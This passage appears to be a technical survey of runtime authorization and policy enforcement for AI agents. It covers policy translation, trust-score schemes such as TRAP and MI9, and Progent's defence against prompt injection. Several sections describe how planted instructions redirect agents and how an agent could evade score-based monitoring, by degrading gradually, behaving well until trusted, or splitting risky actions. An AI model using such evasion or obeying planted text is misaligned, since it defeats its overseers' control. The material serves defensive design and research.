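The repaired rule enforces its condition as written, but checking only whether the user named the target isn't enough to distinguish a legitimate link from an attacker's. For example, if a user asks the agent to summarise the article Bob posted and send it to the team, the agent finds the link by reading the workspace, and it would find an attacker's link the same way.

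The same approach reduces utility much less where users usually name the target themselves. Benign utility fell by 8.3 percentage points for a banking agent and 5 for a travel agent, and both differences are small enough to be due to chance. For Slack, an assistant that completes one task in seven is hardly worth running, so an organisation would have to choose among other options. It could trust additional sources, such as its own list of channels, but Yu and colleagues did not test whether that would let attacks succeed again. It could also hold doubtful messages for a person's approval or accept some risk of attack.

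A high blocking rate can therefore be misleading. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) translated an 88-rule policy for an agent that handles medical records into Cedar. Earlier researchers had hand-coded only 23 of those rules. On the benchmark's ordinary tasks, the new rules blocked 94% to 100% of the recorded runs in which the agent tried to change a record. Mondl and colleagues measured how much of the policy their rules covered but did not test whether an agent could still do its job, so the agents may have been careless, the rules too strict, or both.

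### Checking the meaning and signing off

NOMOS compares rules with tools, which does not show whether a rule matches the policy sentence it was translated from. Suppose a policy lets a user see a patient's medical identifier, but the translated rule opens the patient's whole record. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) report in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* that the structural tests in their earlier system caught only 9.2% of such errors when deliberately planted.

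Their new system adds back-translation, which turns each rule back into an English sentence so that a language model can judge whether the original text states it. The system translated 95.7% of 714 sentences from four datasets faithfully and made errors in the other 31. The check sent 10.5% of the sentences (about 75) to a person, including 26 of the 31 errors, so five errors would still get through.

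*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* describes a stricter variant, in which the model that translates the rule into English is not shown the original sentence, so it cannot copy the wording. The paper also tests whether the rules agree with a model's own reading of the policy, but notes that agreement does not make the rules correct.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) involves the reviewer before the policy exists. For example, a musician shares an album through an app, and band members may download its tracks. If the software records "band member" as a general role, members of any band can download the album. It should instead check whether the user belongs to the band that made the album. The reviewer approves or rejects small pieces like this one, each shown next to the sentence it came from. If the text leaves unclear whether a list of permitted cases is complete,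 the system asks.

From the approved pieces, the system works out which requests the policy must allow and which it must refuse. A logic solver then checks each draft policy against those limits. On 200 test cases, 89.0% of the finished policies permitted exactly the right requests, compared with 66.0% when the same model wrote the policy directly. A language model can also act as the reviewer, but then no person has confirmed the meaning.

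*interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) reduces how much code a person has to read. A model writes a formal specification of the policy, the code that checks it, and a proof that the two match. The proof checker Lean verifies the proof, so the reviewer needs to read only the specification.

### MANTRA: tests that a logic solver cross-checks

Translating a written policy can also produce tests for agents instead of rules that block them. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) starts from a procedural manual, such as a company's rules for buying hardware. A model invents a task, for example a request for a particular monitor, and writes checks on the agent's sequence of tool calls. If the monitor is in stock, the checks require the agent to look it up in the inventory before assigning someone to fetch it, and forbid it from creating a purchase order.

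The model separately describes the same passage of the manual as a world model, which states what each tool requires and what it changes. The logic solver Z3 then searches for sequences of up to 16 tool calls on which the checks and the world model disagree. For example, a sequence might pass every check even though it assigns someone to fetch a monitor that is out of stock. Each disagreement points to an error in one of the two. A language model proposes a repair, and a person can review any unresolved cases.

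Of 703 test cases generated for six domains, 285 passed this process and a final inspection. Anand and colleagues found none in which both versions contained the same mistake. The solver would not detect such a mistake, which could still occur because the same model wrote both versions from the same text. The researchers do not claim that the process guarantees a test matches the original manual.

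They then ran agents built on six models through the tests. Missing calls accounted for 76% of the failed checks. An enforcement point can sometimes prevent this by blocking a later step until the agent makes the required call. When no later step depends on the call, only a test or an audit will reveal the failure.

### Policy-as-Prompt: a model as the judge

*Policy-as-Prompt* (Kholkar and Ahuja, 2025) turns the policy into a prompt for a second model rather than into code. The system reads an application's design documents, extracts rules about acceptable inputs and outputs, and adds examples to produce the prompt. Before deployment, a security engineer approves the prompt, rejects it or requests changes. While the agent runs, the second model judges its inputs and outputs, and the software uses each judgment to allow the message, block it or raise an alert.

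The models available in 2025 did this poorly. The best one found 53.3% of the rules that security engineers had identified for a human resources application, and 19.4% for a security operations centre. GPT-4o, acting as the judge, classified 68% to 73% of the test messages correctly. Current models would probably do better.

Yu and colleagues compared their compiled airline rules with a similar design in which a model acts as a judge, reading the conversation before every call that changes data. The agent completed about as many tasks under either system, but the judge required 347 model calls over 250 conversations, and the conversations took 74% longer on average. When the judge was a small local model, the agent succeeded in all five attempts on 16% of the tasks, compared with 32% under the compiled rules.

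A model can at least try to apply a rule that nobody knows how to express as code. An organisation therefore has to decide which of its rules need a model's judgment.

### Which norms can become runtime rules

Koch (2026), in *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls*, proposes a method for making that decision. He illustrates it with an invented purchasing agent and has not tested it in practice. It has five steps:

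1. State the objective, which may come from a standard, a law or an internal policy.
2. Rewrite it as a record of who acts, what they do, to which resource, under what condition, what the system should decide, what evidence it should keep, and who is accountable.
3. Judge whether software can enforce it while the agent runs.
4. Assign it to one or more of four layers: governance objectives, design, runtime checks, and assurance, which includes audits and monitoring.
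5. Specify the evidence and the accountable owner.

For the third step, Koch gives six criteria. A norm suits runtime enforcement if the harm has to be prevented, the software can observe the relevant facts before the action, the rule is precise, applying it takes little human judgment, mistakes are hard to undo, and the outcome is easy to log.

A rule that purchases above €5,000 need a person's approval meets these criteria. Koch leaves the requirement that the ranking of suppliers stay "fair, explainable, and contestable", which does not meet them, to the design of the ranking, regular audits and human review of exceptions.

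### "Share only what is necessary"

Suppose the hospital's policy also requires the research agent to share only what is necessary for the study. By Koch's criteria, a check before export makes sense, because the hospital cannot take the data back. The software can also identify which fields the dataset contains, but it cannot determine which of them are necessary.

Say the dataset contains names, diagnoses, dates of birth and postcodes. A model could reasonably translate the clause in at least three ways:

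- The agent must remove names before exporting the data. Full dates of birth and postcodes still go to the university.
- The agent may export only the fields listed in the study protocol. If the protocol omits postcodes, they stay at the hospital.
- The agent must send the least detailed version that the analysis can use, such as a patient's age instead of the date of birth.

All three versions could pass NOMOS's checks, since each can refer to real tools and arguments. Back-translation would show that each is more specific than the original clause, and a logic solver could find a dataset on which two of them give different results. Neither method would show which version the hospital should adopt, and testers could not write the correct answer for postcodes until somebody had made that choice. A model acting as a judge would give an answer, but it would be setting the hospital's policy case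 by case.

The clause leaves out what the data must be necessary for. The purpose could be the analyses in the approved protocol, or any later research the university has in mind. The clause also leaves open how much accuracy the study should give up to protect patients. A capable model can list the possible readings and recommend one, but the hospital is responsible for the choice, so someone with the authority to make it has to approve it.

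The runtime rule is then simple. If the privacy officer approved only diagnosis, age in years and the first half of the postcode for this study, the enforcement point would refuse any export that contained anything else. The officer would be responsible for the list of approved fields, and auditors would periodically check whether it still suited the study.

Clauses that look precise can require the same kind of choice. The airline's policy requires the customer's explicit confirmation before the agent changes a booking. If every change needs its own "yes", 66.3% of the unprotected agent's changes broke the policy, compared with 36.8% if one "yes" can cover several changes the agent announced together. Yu and colleagues consider the stricter reading closer to the wording, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which they used as a second judge, applied the looser one.

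## Adjusting decisions and authority to an agent's history and risk

A rule can produce different results on different days even if nobody edits it. Suppose the hospital's policy lets the research agent export data only while the agent's authority level is 3 or higher. If software lowers the level below 3 overnight because the agent has behaved strangely, a request that succeeded on Monday fails on Tuesday. Nobody has to review or deploy a new version of the policy for this to happen.

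### Usage control and risk-adaptive access control

Conventional access control usually checks permission once, before access begins. Under Park and Sandhu's 2004 usage control model (UCON), software keeps checking the conditions throughout use and withdraws access when they stop holding. Use can also change the facts on which the next decision depends. For example, if a clinic lets a researcher open 50 records a day, each record she opens reduces the number she has left. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) traces continuous authorization for agents back to this model.

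Risk-adaptive access control bases decisions on the user's role and on an estimate of risk, which weighs the possible harm of granting a request against the current need for access. In an emergency, a doctor might therefore see a record that the system would normally withhold. Kandala, Sandhu and Bhamidipati published a general framework for such models in 2011.

Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, argue that agents need this kind of adjustment because an agent keeps its permissions even after reading a web page that contains an attacker's instructions. They propose a safety margin ratio,

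SMR = (*T*_B × *T*_I) / *R*,

where *T*_B is trust in the information the agent has taken in, *T*_I is trust in its plan, and *R* is the damage the action could do. The system runs the action if the ratio reaches an upper threshold, asks a person if it lies between two thresholds, and blocks the action if it falls below the lower one.

Suppose the thresholds are 1 and 2, and the two trust values are 0.9 and 0.8, which multiply to 0.72. An action with a risk of 0.3 has a trust-to-risk ratio of 2.4, so it runs. At a risk of 0.6 the ratio is 1.2, so a person decides. At a risk of 0.9 the ratio is 0.8, so the system blocks the action. If the agent then reads a suspicious page and trust in its information drops from 0.9 to 0.4, the ratio for the first action falls to about 1.07, and that action now needs a person's approval.

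Shi and colleagues also argue that fixed permissions fail because the same permitted action can be harmless or harmful depending on the situation. An agent with permission to read email can use it to summarise meeting notes or to collect password reset links. This argument is better than their proof, which rests on the halting problem: no program can work out in advance, for every possible agent, whether the agent will ever attempt a forbidden action. That is true, but an enforcement point only has to refuse the action when the agent attempts it.

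### Combining scores and setting a risk budget

Most of Kaptein and colleagues' example path-based policies score a proposed action as 0 or 1, but a few return a probability of violation in between. Their policy against data leaks returns 0 unless the action sends data outside the organisation. In that case, it returns the highest sensitivity level the agent has accessed during the task, divided by the maximum level. If the hospital grades its data from 0 to 5 and the research agent has read level 3 records, any email to an outsider scores 0.6, whereas it would score 0 if the agent had read only level 0 records.

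Several policies usually apply to one action, so the policy engine combines their scores:

v = 1 − Π(1 − π_j).

With scores of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05, this gives v = 1 − 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.316. Multiplying the probabilities of complying with each policy gives the probability of complying with all three only if the violations are independent. If the two less likely violations occur only when the most likely one does, the true probability of at least one violation is 0.20. If no two violations can occur together, it is 0.35.

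The gap between the combined score and the real probability of a violation widens as an organisation adds policies, because many of them depend on the same facts. Twenty policies that each return 0.05 produce a combined score of 0.64. If all twenty scores reflect the same uncertainty, such as whether a file contains patient data, the real probability is still 0.05. Kaptein and colleagues warn that many low scores can together block an action that no single policy would have blocked. They recommend only recording a new policy's scores at first, before letting it block actions.

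A decision function uses the combined score to determine whether the engine lets the action pass, blocks it and ends the task, or "steers" the agent by adding a hint to its context, alerting someone or asking for approval. The organisation sets the thresholds between these outcomes. An approval becomes a step in the agent's path, so a policy that checks for approval returns a lower score the next time it runs.

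Kaptein and colleagues also set a limit for all of an organisation's agents together. The aim is to get as much useful work as possible from the agents while keeping

E[Σ v_T] ≤ B,

where v_T is the combined score at the last step of a task and B is the risk budget. A budget of 0.1 means that the organisation accepts an expected 0.1 violating tasks at any moment. If 20 agents are each finishing a task with a score of 0.01, the total is 0.2, which is twice the budget. Kaptein and colleagues leave it to the organisation to decide which tasks to stop in that case.

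Counting only the last step creates a loophole. Suppose the engine lets an agent email confidential data at a score of 0.6, and the agent then finishes by saving a note to a local file. The leak policy scores the note 0, so the email never counts against the budget. The engine could fix this by carrying the task's highest score forward to its end. The budget also treats all violations alike, so a missing form counts as much as a leaked patient record, although Kaptein and colleagues point out that an organisation can easily add a weight for each kind.

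### TRAP: fast restriction and slow restoration

A violation score concerns one proposed action. Software can also rate the agent as a whole and give it more or less authority over time. The Trust-Responsive Authorization Policy (TRAP), which Shihab, Felde and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI*, specify and test, does this with a single score. At regular intervals it combines trust *T*, stability *S* and risk *R*, each between 0 and 1:

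g = 0.5*T* + 0.3*S* − 0.2*R*.

Five cut-offs, at 0.20, 0.35, 0.50, 0.65 and 0.80, divide the scores into six bands, numbered from level 0 (least authority) to level 5 (most). The agent starts at the level that matches its first score. After that, TRAP applies three rules in order:

1. If the score has dropped by more than 0.10 since the previous interval, the agent falls at once to the level that matches the new score.
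2. Otherwise, if the score is at least 0.05 above the top of the agent's current band, TRAP counts the interval towards a promotion. After three such intervals in a row, the agent rises by one level.
3. Otherwise, the level stays the same and the count returns to zero.

An agent with trust of 0.70, stability of 0.75 and risk of 0.20 scores 0.35 + 0.225 − 0.04 = 0.535, which puts it at level 3. Something then goes wrong, and these values change to 0.40, 0.60 and 0.70. The new score is 0.20 + 0.18 − 0.14 = 0.24. The drop of 0.295 is well over the limit, so the agent falls straight to level 1.

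If the agent recovers completely, its score returns to 0.535. Rising from level 1 to level 2 requires a score of at least 0.40 for three intervals, so the agent soon reaches level 2. But rising to level 3 requires a score of 0.55, so the agent stays at level 2 while its score remains at 0.535. Another agent in the same condition that never had a bad spell stays at level 3.

If the same decline happens in five equal steps, the score goes from 0.535 to 0.476, 0.417, 0.358, 0.299 and 0.240. Each drop is only 0.059, so the first rule never applies, and the agent keeps its level 3 authority with a score that matches level 1. TRAP has no other way to lower a level, so an agent whose score fell slowly enough would keep its authority however low the score went.

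Shihab and colleagues measured this on 100 simulated records of an agent's trust, stability and risk, each 100 intervals long. Conditions worsen at interval 40 and begin to improve at interval 60. They compared TRAP with a symmetric rule, which needs three intervals of evidence to lower an agent's level as well as to raise it. They mainly measured excess authority, the number of the 20 bad intervals in which an agent's level was higher than its score supported.

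| Intervals of excess authority, out of 20 | Abrupt decline | Spread over 5 intervals | Spread over 10 | Spread over 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 0.8 | 18.9 | 18.2 | 15.9 |
| Symmetric rule | 9.8 | 10.1 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Level never changes | 19.9 | 19.1 | 17.9 | 15.4 |

TRAP performs much better than the other two when the decline is abrupt, but about as badly as a system that never adjusts authority when the decline is gradual. It lowered the agent's level in only 4 of the 100 records when the decline took 5 intervals, and in none when it took 10 or 20. TRAP's figure falls in the last column only because a slower decline takes longer to bring the score below the agent's level.

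The symmetric rule would have caught the five-step decline above. It starts counting when the score is more than 0.05 below the bottom of the current band (here, below 0.45). The score is below 0.45 at the second, third and fourth steps, so the agent drops to level 2 at the fourth. If the score then stays at 0.24, the agent reaches level 1 two intervals after the decline ends. Shihab and colleagues suggest combining the two approaches, with an immediate cut after a sharp drop and a slower one whenever the score stays too low, but have not tested this. Making TRAP's first rule more sensitive would not be enough, because a limit of 0.05 would catch the decline over five steps but miss the same decline spread over ten.

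After an abrupt decline, TRAP also restored some authority sooner than the symmetric rule, after 10.7 intervals on average compared with 17.1, even though it is meant to restore authority slowly. Both rules promote agents in the same way, so the difference must come from the level at which the agents start. An agent that TRAP has demoted to a lower level has a lower cut-off to clear for its first promotion. The two rules restored authority at the same time on 65 of the 99 records where both restored it.

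An agent's level depends heavily on its history. Shihab and colleagues summarise an earlier study in which researchers varied only how an agent had reached each of 50 combinations of trust, stability and risk. For every combination, the highest and lowest levels the agent could hold were three apart. An administrator who sees that an agent is at level 3 therefore learns little about its current trust, stability or risk.

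All of these results come from synthetic numbers. The experiments used no language model, the levels did not correspond to actual permissions, and the researchers chose the weights and cut-offs without fitting them to data. The results show how the rule behaves when given a trust value, which is enough to reveal the problem with gradual decline.

### Rejecting approvals that have gone stale

Lowering an agent's authority has no effect on an action already approved and waiting in a queue. Shajari describes a trading agent whose approved order is still queued when new evidence lowers the agent's trading limit. The program that processes the queue submits the order anyway because it was already approved.

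Shajari's design, Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization (ACCA), numbers each state of an agent's authority. This number, called an authority epoch, increases whenever the authority is expanded or reduced. If the order was approved in epoch 41 and the lower limit begins epoch 42, the enforcement point refuses to submit the order because the numbers differ. The agent can apply for a new approval under the current limit.

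ACCA determines an agent's authority from evidence, such as test results, within a ceiling set by the principal. The evidence must be valid and must apply to the present situation. A test of a trading strategy in calm markets is still valid during a crash, but it no longer supports letting the agent trade alone. An agent can therefore lose authority even when its model, tools and credentials haven't changed.

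Shajari built a prototype on an open-source trading program with a simulated broker. The ceiling was $30,000 per order, and the policy let the agent place orders of up to $10,000 by itself. When the market entered conditions the tests had not covered, the system lowered the limit to $1,000 and replaced live trading with permission only to propose orders. It restored the earlier authority when the market returned to normal. In another test, a more risk-tolerant policy given the same evidence kept live trading and set the limit at $5,000.

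The system also has to ignore changes that don't matter, or it would keep cancelling good approvals. When Shajari changed the colour theme of a dashboard, the epoch stayed the same and an earlier approval still worked. But when the agent presented an approval from epoch 1 during epoch 2, the gateway refused it before any request reached the broker. These tests checked whether the program follows its design. In practice, somebody must first declare which evidence depends on which conditions, and software must detect when those conditions change.

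Checking the epoch does not catch every stale approval. For example, the hospital's privacy officer might approve the export of the study dataset and then withdraw the approval while the upload is still in the queue. The agent's general authority would not change, so neither would its epoch. Shajari proposes a second version number for such cases, but the prototype does not include it. The hospital's Rego rule looks up the approvals each time it runs, so it would also catch the withdrawal, but only if the enforcement point runs it again just before the upload.

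Even then, authority can change between the check and the action. To rule this out, the system that carries out the action has to compare the epoch in the same transaction as the action. A hospital can arrange that for its own database but probably not for the university's server, and a new epoch cannot retrieve a file that the server has already accepted.

### Containing an agent by degrees

When monitoring software finds a serious problem, the obvious response is to shut the agent down. In *MI9*, Wang, Singhal and colleagues (2025), who developed their framework at the bank Barclays, explain why this can make matters worse. A trading agent that stops halfway through a series of trades may leave the bank exposed to losses that the remaining trades would have offset. They propose four levels of containment:

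1. The agent keeps working, but the system records more of what it does and asks a person to confirm high-risk decisions.
2. The agent finishes its current task but cannot start a new plan or change its goals until someone has reviewed it.
3. The system withdraws some of the agent's tools or replaces them with safer versions, such as read-only access to a database.
4. The agent moves to a closed environment where its tools return realistic but simulated responses, so reviewers can watch what it does without risk.

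The agent can still be terminated if these measures fail. The hospital might use the third level for a research agent that has begun querying the records of patients outside its study. The agent could still analyse the data it already has, but not fetch more records or send anything out. If it has started other agents, the system may have to restrict them too, because they could otherwise finish the work the first agent can no longer do.

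The level depends partly on MI9's Agency-Risk Index. Assessors give an agent 0 to 3 points on each of 12 criteria and divide the total by 36. Four criteria cover autonomy, four adaptability and four continuity (how much the agent remembers between sessions). An agent that scores 6, 3 and 6 on the three groups has an index of 15/36, or 0.42, which puts it in the second of four tiers. A higher tier brings closer monitoring and stronger containment for the same violation.

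The index measures how independently an agent can act but leaves out how much harm it could do. None of the 12 criteria concerns the sensitivity of the agent's data or the size of the payments it can make. A simple agent with access to every patient record could be placed in the lowest tier. Wang and colleagues suggest that organisations consider factors such as business impact when setting their own containment rules. For the hospital, those factors would probably matter more than the index.

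MI9 also monitors for slow changes that TRAP misses. It records which tools an agent normally uses for a given goal and in what order, then measures how far recent behaviour differs from that pattern. Because it compares behaviour with this baseline rather than with the previous interval, a series of small changes can add up to an alert. Drift alone leads to closer monitoring or a review, since the agent may have found a better way to work. If an agent keeps the same stated goal but starts taking much larger market positions, MI9 can limit their size until someone has investigated.

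Wang and colleagues tested the MI9 framework on 1,033 synthetic scenarios and report that it detected 99.8% of violations, compared with 94.0% for the standard monitoring tool OpenTelemetry combined with Open Policy Agent. However, Google's Gemini models wrote the scenarios, generated the logs of how each system responded, and judged the results, so the comparison is weak evidence of how the systems would perform with real agents. Even in this test, MI9 stopped only 58% of the attempted violations before they took effect, compared with 12% for the other combination.

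### Risk along a delegation chain

An agent may have a spotless record even when an agent earlier in the delegation chain is compromised. In *Agent-ZTA*, Khan and Syed (2026) consider a user who delegates a task to agent A. A passes part of it to B, and B passes part to C. An attacker then takes control of A. C still has valid credentials and is requesting an action it is permitted to take, so a check of C alone would approve the request.

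The design separates the authority C received through the chain, *D*, from the authority it can currently use, *E*. Each agent can pass on only what it has, and *E* must always lie within *D*. The engine also checks the security status of every agent further up the chain that the policy treats as relevant to the request. In one example, C may read and write a protected file. When monitoring software reports that A's security status has worsened, C loses the right to write but can still read. C's credentials do not change, so the engine can restore the right later without issuing new ones.

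Problems also travel in the other direction, since C may return contaminated results to B after reading a document with planted instructions. The engine then reassesses what B and A do with that branch of the work, while their unrelated tasks continue normally. It can put the branch in a restricted mode or in a "jail" that permits only a short list of harmless operations. If it has no recent information about the status of a relevant agent, it denies the request.

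Khan and Syed work through cases by hand and report no measurements. They also leave the detection of compromised agents to other software, so a false alarm has the same effect as a real one. An attacker who cannot steal anything could still disrupt an organisation by making one agent look compromised and letting the restrictions spread. Limiting the damage to one branch helps. For tools that depend on each other, *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks* (2026) instead applies a damping factor, 0.5 by default, that weakens a change in trust as it spreads. This reduces the harm from false alarms but also weakens the response to real compromises.

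None of this stops agents from combining permissions that are safe separately. According to Surapani and colleagues, the two main unresolved gaps in agent authorization are runtime enforcement and limits on the combined effect of a series of permitted actions.

### Calibrating and protecting the scores

These methods all depend on numbers or labels that someone has to produce. *Governance-as-a-Service* (Pervez, Gaurav and colleagues, 2025) calculates a trust score from an agent's record of following the rules, giving more weight to serious violations. Kaptein and colleagues observe that this system mainly checks the content of an agent's output for problems such as misinformation or hate speech. A good score would therefore be weak evidence that the agent's sequence of actions is safe.

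A score built on past behaviour also needs a rule for how long a violation counts. *Governance-Aware Agent Telemetry for Closed-Loop Enforcement in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) defines an agent's violation history as every event within a fixed time window that the system did not simply allow. A one-day window would exclude a file leak from last week, but a one-year window may keep a violation on record so long that a team finds it easier to replace the agent than to rehabilitate it.

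A score works as a probability only if it is calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the actions a policy scores at 0.7 turn out to be violations. Checking this requires recorded actions that people have judged one by one, and Kaptein and colleagues report that not enough of this data exists yet. They consider this the central open problem of their framework. For now, the policy engine from Kyvvu, the company where they work, uses its scores as severity ratings.

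Risk scores for rare violations are especially hard to calibrate. If one export in a thousand breaks a rule, the hospital would have to review tens of thousands of exports to learn whether a score of 0.001 is accurate. Severity ratings can still put requests in a sensible order for human review, but adding them up and comparing the total with a budget of, say, 0.1 expected violations has no clear meaning, because such a budget only works if the scores are actual probabilities.

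A second problem is that an agent, or an attacker who controls it, may learn how the score works. Under TRAP, an attacker would let the agent's behaviour worsen gradually. If the score is based on past conduct, the agent could behave well until it had earned enough authority to do serious damage. It could also split a risky action into several that each score below the threshold.

Kaptein and colleagues assume that agents do not plan around the checks in this way, but they call the assumption fragile. An agent with long-term memory and access to its own scores could learn which paths avoid intervention. They suggest simulating the agent's next few steps before approving the current one, but this would probably require a model, whose predictions could be wrong. An organisation can reduce the risk more simply by hiding the scores from the agent and basing some limits on running totals, such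 as the number of records exported in a month.

The agent must also have no influence over the inputs. Khan and Syed's engine ignores what an agent reports about its own security. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) applies the same principle to organisations that train a shared model without pooling their data. A separate verifier checks each participant's evidence, and the system calculates trust only from the measurements that pass.

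### Keeping absolute prohibitions outside the score

Some rules should hold however trustworthy an agent seems. A weighted sum cannot guarantee this, because a good value for one factor can offset a bad value for another. Under TRAP, an agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 even at maximum risk, which is enough for level 3. Because risk has a weight of only 0.2, a rise in risk must also exceed 0.5 to trigger an immediate restriction by itself. The ratio that Shi and colleagues propose has a similar weakness. If trust is high enough, an action that breaks a rule can still run unless someone has assigned it a very high risk.

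The formula from Kaptein and colleagues handles this better. If one policy returns 1, the combined score is 1 whatever the others return, so an absolute prohibition holds as long as the engine blocks every action with a score of 1. The risk budget alone does not protect a prohibition in this way, because it limits only a total. A task that is certain to end in a violation adds 1 to that total. This would exceed a budget of 0.1, but an organisation with many agents and a budget of 2 could allow the violation.

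It is more reliable to check the prohibitions first and calculate a score only for the actions that pass. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* does this for its participants. If a participant fails a mandatory check of its identity, data integrity, evidence or policy compliance, the system quarantines its contribution, and good results elsewhere cannot compensate. Similarly, a developer could write a Claude Code hook that calculates a risk score and uses it to refuse an agent's tool call, but a favourable score would not override a deny rule.

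The authority that a score can grant also needs an upper limit. In both ACCA and Agent-ZTA, software can reduce an agent's authority and later restore it, but never beyond its original bounds. Only someone entitled to grant more authority can extend those bounds.

At the hospital, the engine would first check whether the privacy officer has approved the export. If not, it would refuse, even if the research agent has made a thousand exports without incident. If the officer has approved, the engine would then check the score, and it could still withhold the dataset if the agent has just read a suspicious file or started behaving unusually.

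## Changing the rules while agents are running

A risk score can change what an agent may do without changing the policy. Sometimes the policy itself has to change during a task, because the agent has learned something the policy's author could not know. The fixed rules for the Slack workspace failed because the agent often had to look up a target that the user had not named.

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write a policy for each task and revise it as the agent works. Software can tighten the policy by itself but needs approval to loosen it. (This is a different group from the one that proposed the safety margin ratio.)

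### How Progent writes and revises a policy

A Progent policy is a list of rules. Each rule allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. The engine checks the forbid rules first and refuses any call that matches no rule. By default, the agent receives a message with the reason for a refusal, so it can try another way to finish the task.

Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out the tasks in an email titled "TODOs for the week". The model reads the request and the list of tools, and writes a policy that allows only a search for that email. The tasks turn out to be summarizing recent messages and posting the summary to the user's Slack account. The agent now needs to read emails, look up the account and send a Slack message, so the model drafts a policy that also allows the tools for those three steps. Once the agent has found the user's Slack name, the model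 limits Slack messages to that recipient.

One of the recent emails contains a planted instruction to forward the whole inbox to an outsider. The agent tries, but the call fails because no rule allows it to send email. The agent then posts the summary as planned.

The model revises the policy in two steps. After a tool call, it first judges whether the result could require a policy change. It sees the user's request, the tools and the call, but not the result, so text planted in the result cannot influence this judgment. If a change may be needed, the model then reads the result and the current policy and writes a new version.

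A logic solver compares the two versions. If the new one allows nothing that the old one blocked, the software applies it at once. Otherwise, an approver must accept it. The approver can be a person or a setting that automatically accepts or rejects such changes, either for all tools or for particular ones. In the example, adding the three tools needs approval, but limiting the Slack recipient does not. If the planted text led the model to add a permission to send email, that change would also need approval.

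### Testing whether a new policy only tightens the old one

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that a policy *P* allows. A new policy *P′* only tightens the old one if

*A*(*P′*) ⊆ *A*(*P*).

The solver checks each tool for arguments that *P′* would allow and *P* would refuse. If it proves that there are none for any tool, the new policy is a subset of the old one.

Suppose the hospital lets its research agent export up to 500 approved records at a time to the partner university. The solver would treat three possible replacements for this rule as follows:

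| Proposed rule | A call that only the new rule allows | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 200 records, to the university | None | Applies at once |
| Up to 1,000 records, to the university | 600 records to the university | Needs approval |
| Up to 100 records, to the university or its statistics contractor | 50 records to the contractor | Needs approval |

The last rule is stricter about size but looser about recipients, so neither policy is a subset of the other. Progent treats every such change as a loosening, which is the safe choice, although the hospital might consider the new rule stricter overall. The hospital could split the change, applying the limit of 100 records immediately and asking for approval only to add the contractor.

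### Attack rates with and without human review

Shi, He and their co-authors tested Progent on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers wrote a fixed list of harmless read-only tools that the agent could always use, and GPT-4o wrote the rest of the policies.

| Policy on AgentDojo | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| None | 39.9% |
| Model writes a policy once and never updates it | 2.5% |
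| Model updates it, and software accepts every loosening | 1.0% |
| Model updates it, and software rejects every loosening | Slightly below 1.0% |
| A person reviews the first policy and every loosening | 0% |

Most of the protection comes from the first policy, which the model writes before it reads anything from outside. Updates matter more for getting work done. When every loosening of the policy was accepted, the agent completed more tasks than under a fixed policy.

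The 0% in the last row assumes a careful reviewer who never lets the agent send money to arbitrary recipients and rejects malicious addresses. The reviewer's workload looks manageable, since only 6% of the updates loosened the policy. But that is a share of updates, not tasks, so one long task could produce several requests.

On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, the model wrote all the rules, and the share of successful attacks fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In most of the attacks that still succeeded, the attacker's tool had a name and description very similar to a legitimate tool's. Hand-written rules reduced the share to 0%, but the people who wrote them had additional knowledge, such as which tools to trust.

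Progent also helped agents that already resisted attacks well. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the agent, attacks on AgentDojo succeeded 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it. The attack success rate also stayed below 5% with every model the researchers tried for writing the policies. All of these models date from 2025 or earlier.

The researchers excluded two AgentDojo attacks that steer the agent towards a different but genuine hotel. Booking a hotel is part of the user's task, so a policy that allows the task also allows the attack. Progent cannot stop an attack that uses only permitted tool calls.

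### Planted text that targets the update

A model that reads untrusted content and then rewrites the rules may write the rules an attacker wants. Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026) raise this objection to Progent in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*. They argue that its two-step update still relies on the model to ignore malicious instructions in a tool's output. They recommend evaluating updates with a separate model, isolated from the one that runs the agent.

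Shi and colleagues answer the general objection with the solver check, which Villa and colleagues do not discuss. A deceived model can draft a looser policy, but the policy has no effect until someone approves it.

This answer depends on the approver. In the main experiments, the software accepted every loosening, so the solver check blocked nothing. The 1.0% figure therefore reflects how well the models resisted the attacks and how tightly they wrote the rules. Planted text aimed at the update itself, such as an instruction to allow all tools, raised the success rate only marginally, as did an automated system that searches for effective attacks. These tests also used automatic approval. The experiments did not measure how often ordinary users would approve a malicious request.

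A separate model would not remove the problem either. Some model has to read the tool result that contains the recipient's name in order to limit Slack messages to the right recipient, and an attacker may have written other parts of that result.

### Where the safeguard falls short

Tightening a policy can also do harm. Suppose the research agent must delete the hospital's exported records when the six months are up. An update that removes its permission to delete files doesn't allow any new calls, so the software applies it without asking anyone, and the agent misses the deadline.

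A second comparison could prevent this. Before tightening a policy, the engine would check that the new version still allows every call that an outstanding obligation requires. Progent cannot make this check because its policies contain no obligations, as Joshi and colleagues point out.

An attacker could exploit the same weakness. Planted text might cause the model to remove tools an agent needs, which would stop the work without stealing anything. Restoring the tools would count as loosening the rules and require approval. If the software rejects every such change, the agent cannot get the tools back during that task.

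The subset test would also miss some loosened rules in a language with dispensations, such as AgenticRei's. Suppose an agent must report each export to the privacy officer, and a new dispensation lifts that duty. The agent can make the same calls as before, so the test would show no difference, even though the officer no longer receives the reports. To catch this change, an engine would have to compare duties separately from permissions.

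The test also doesn't account for how much harm a change could do, so permission to read a public calendar needs approval just as permission to transfer money does. An organisation can approve harmless kinds of change in advance, but someone has to decide which kinds are harmless. If the first policy was too broad, the test doesn't correct it, and later versions can stay just as broad without triggering a review.

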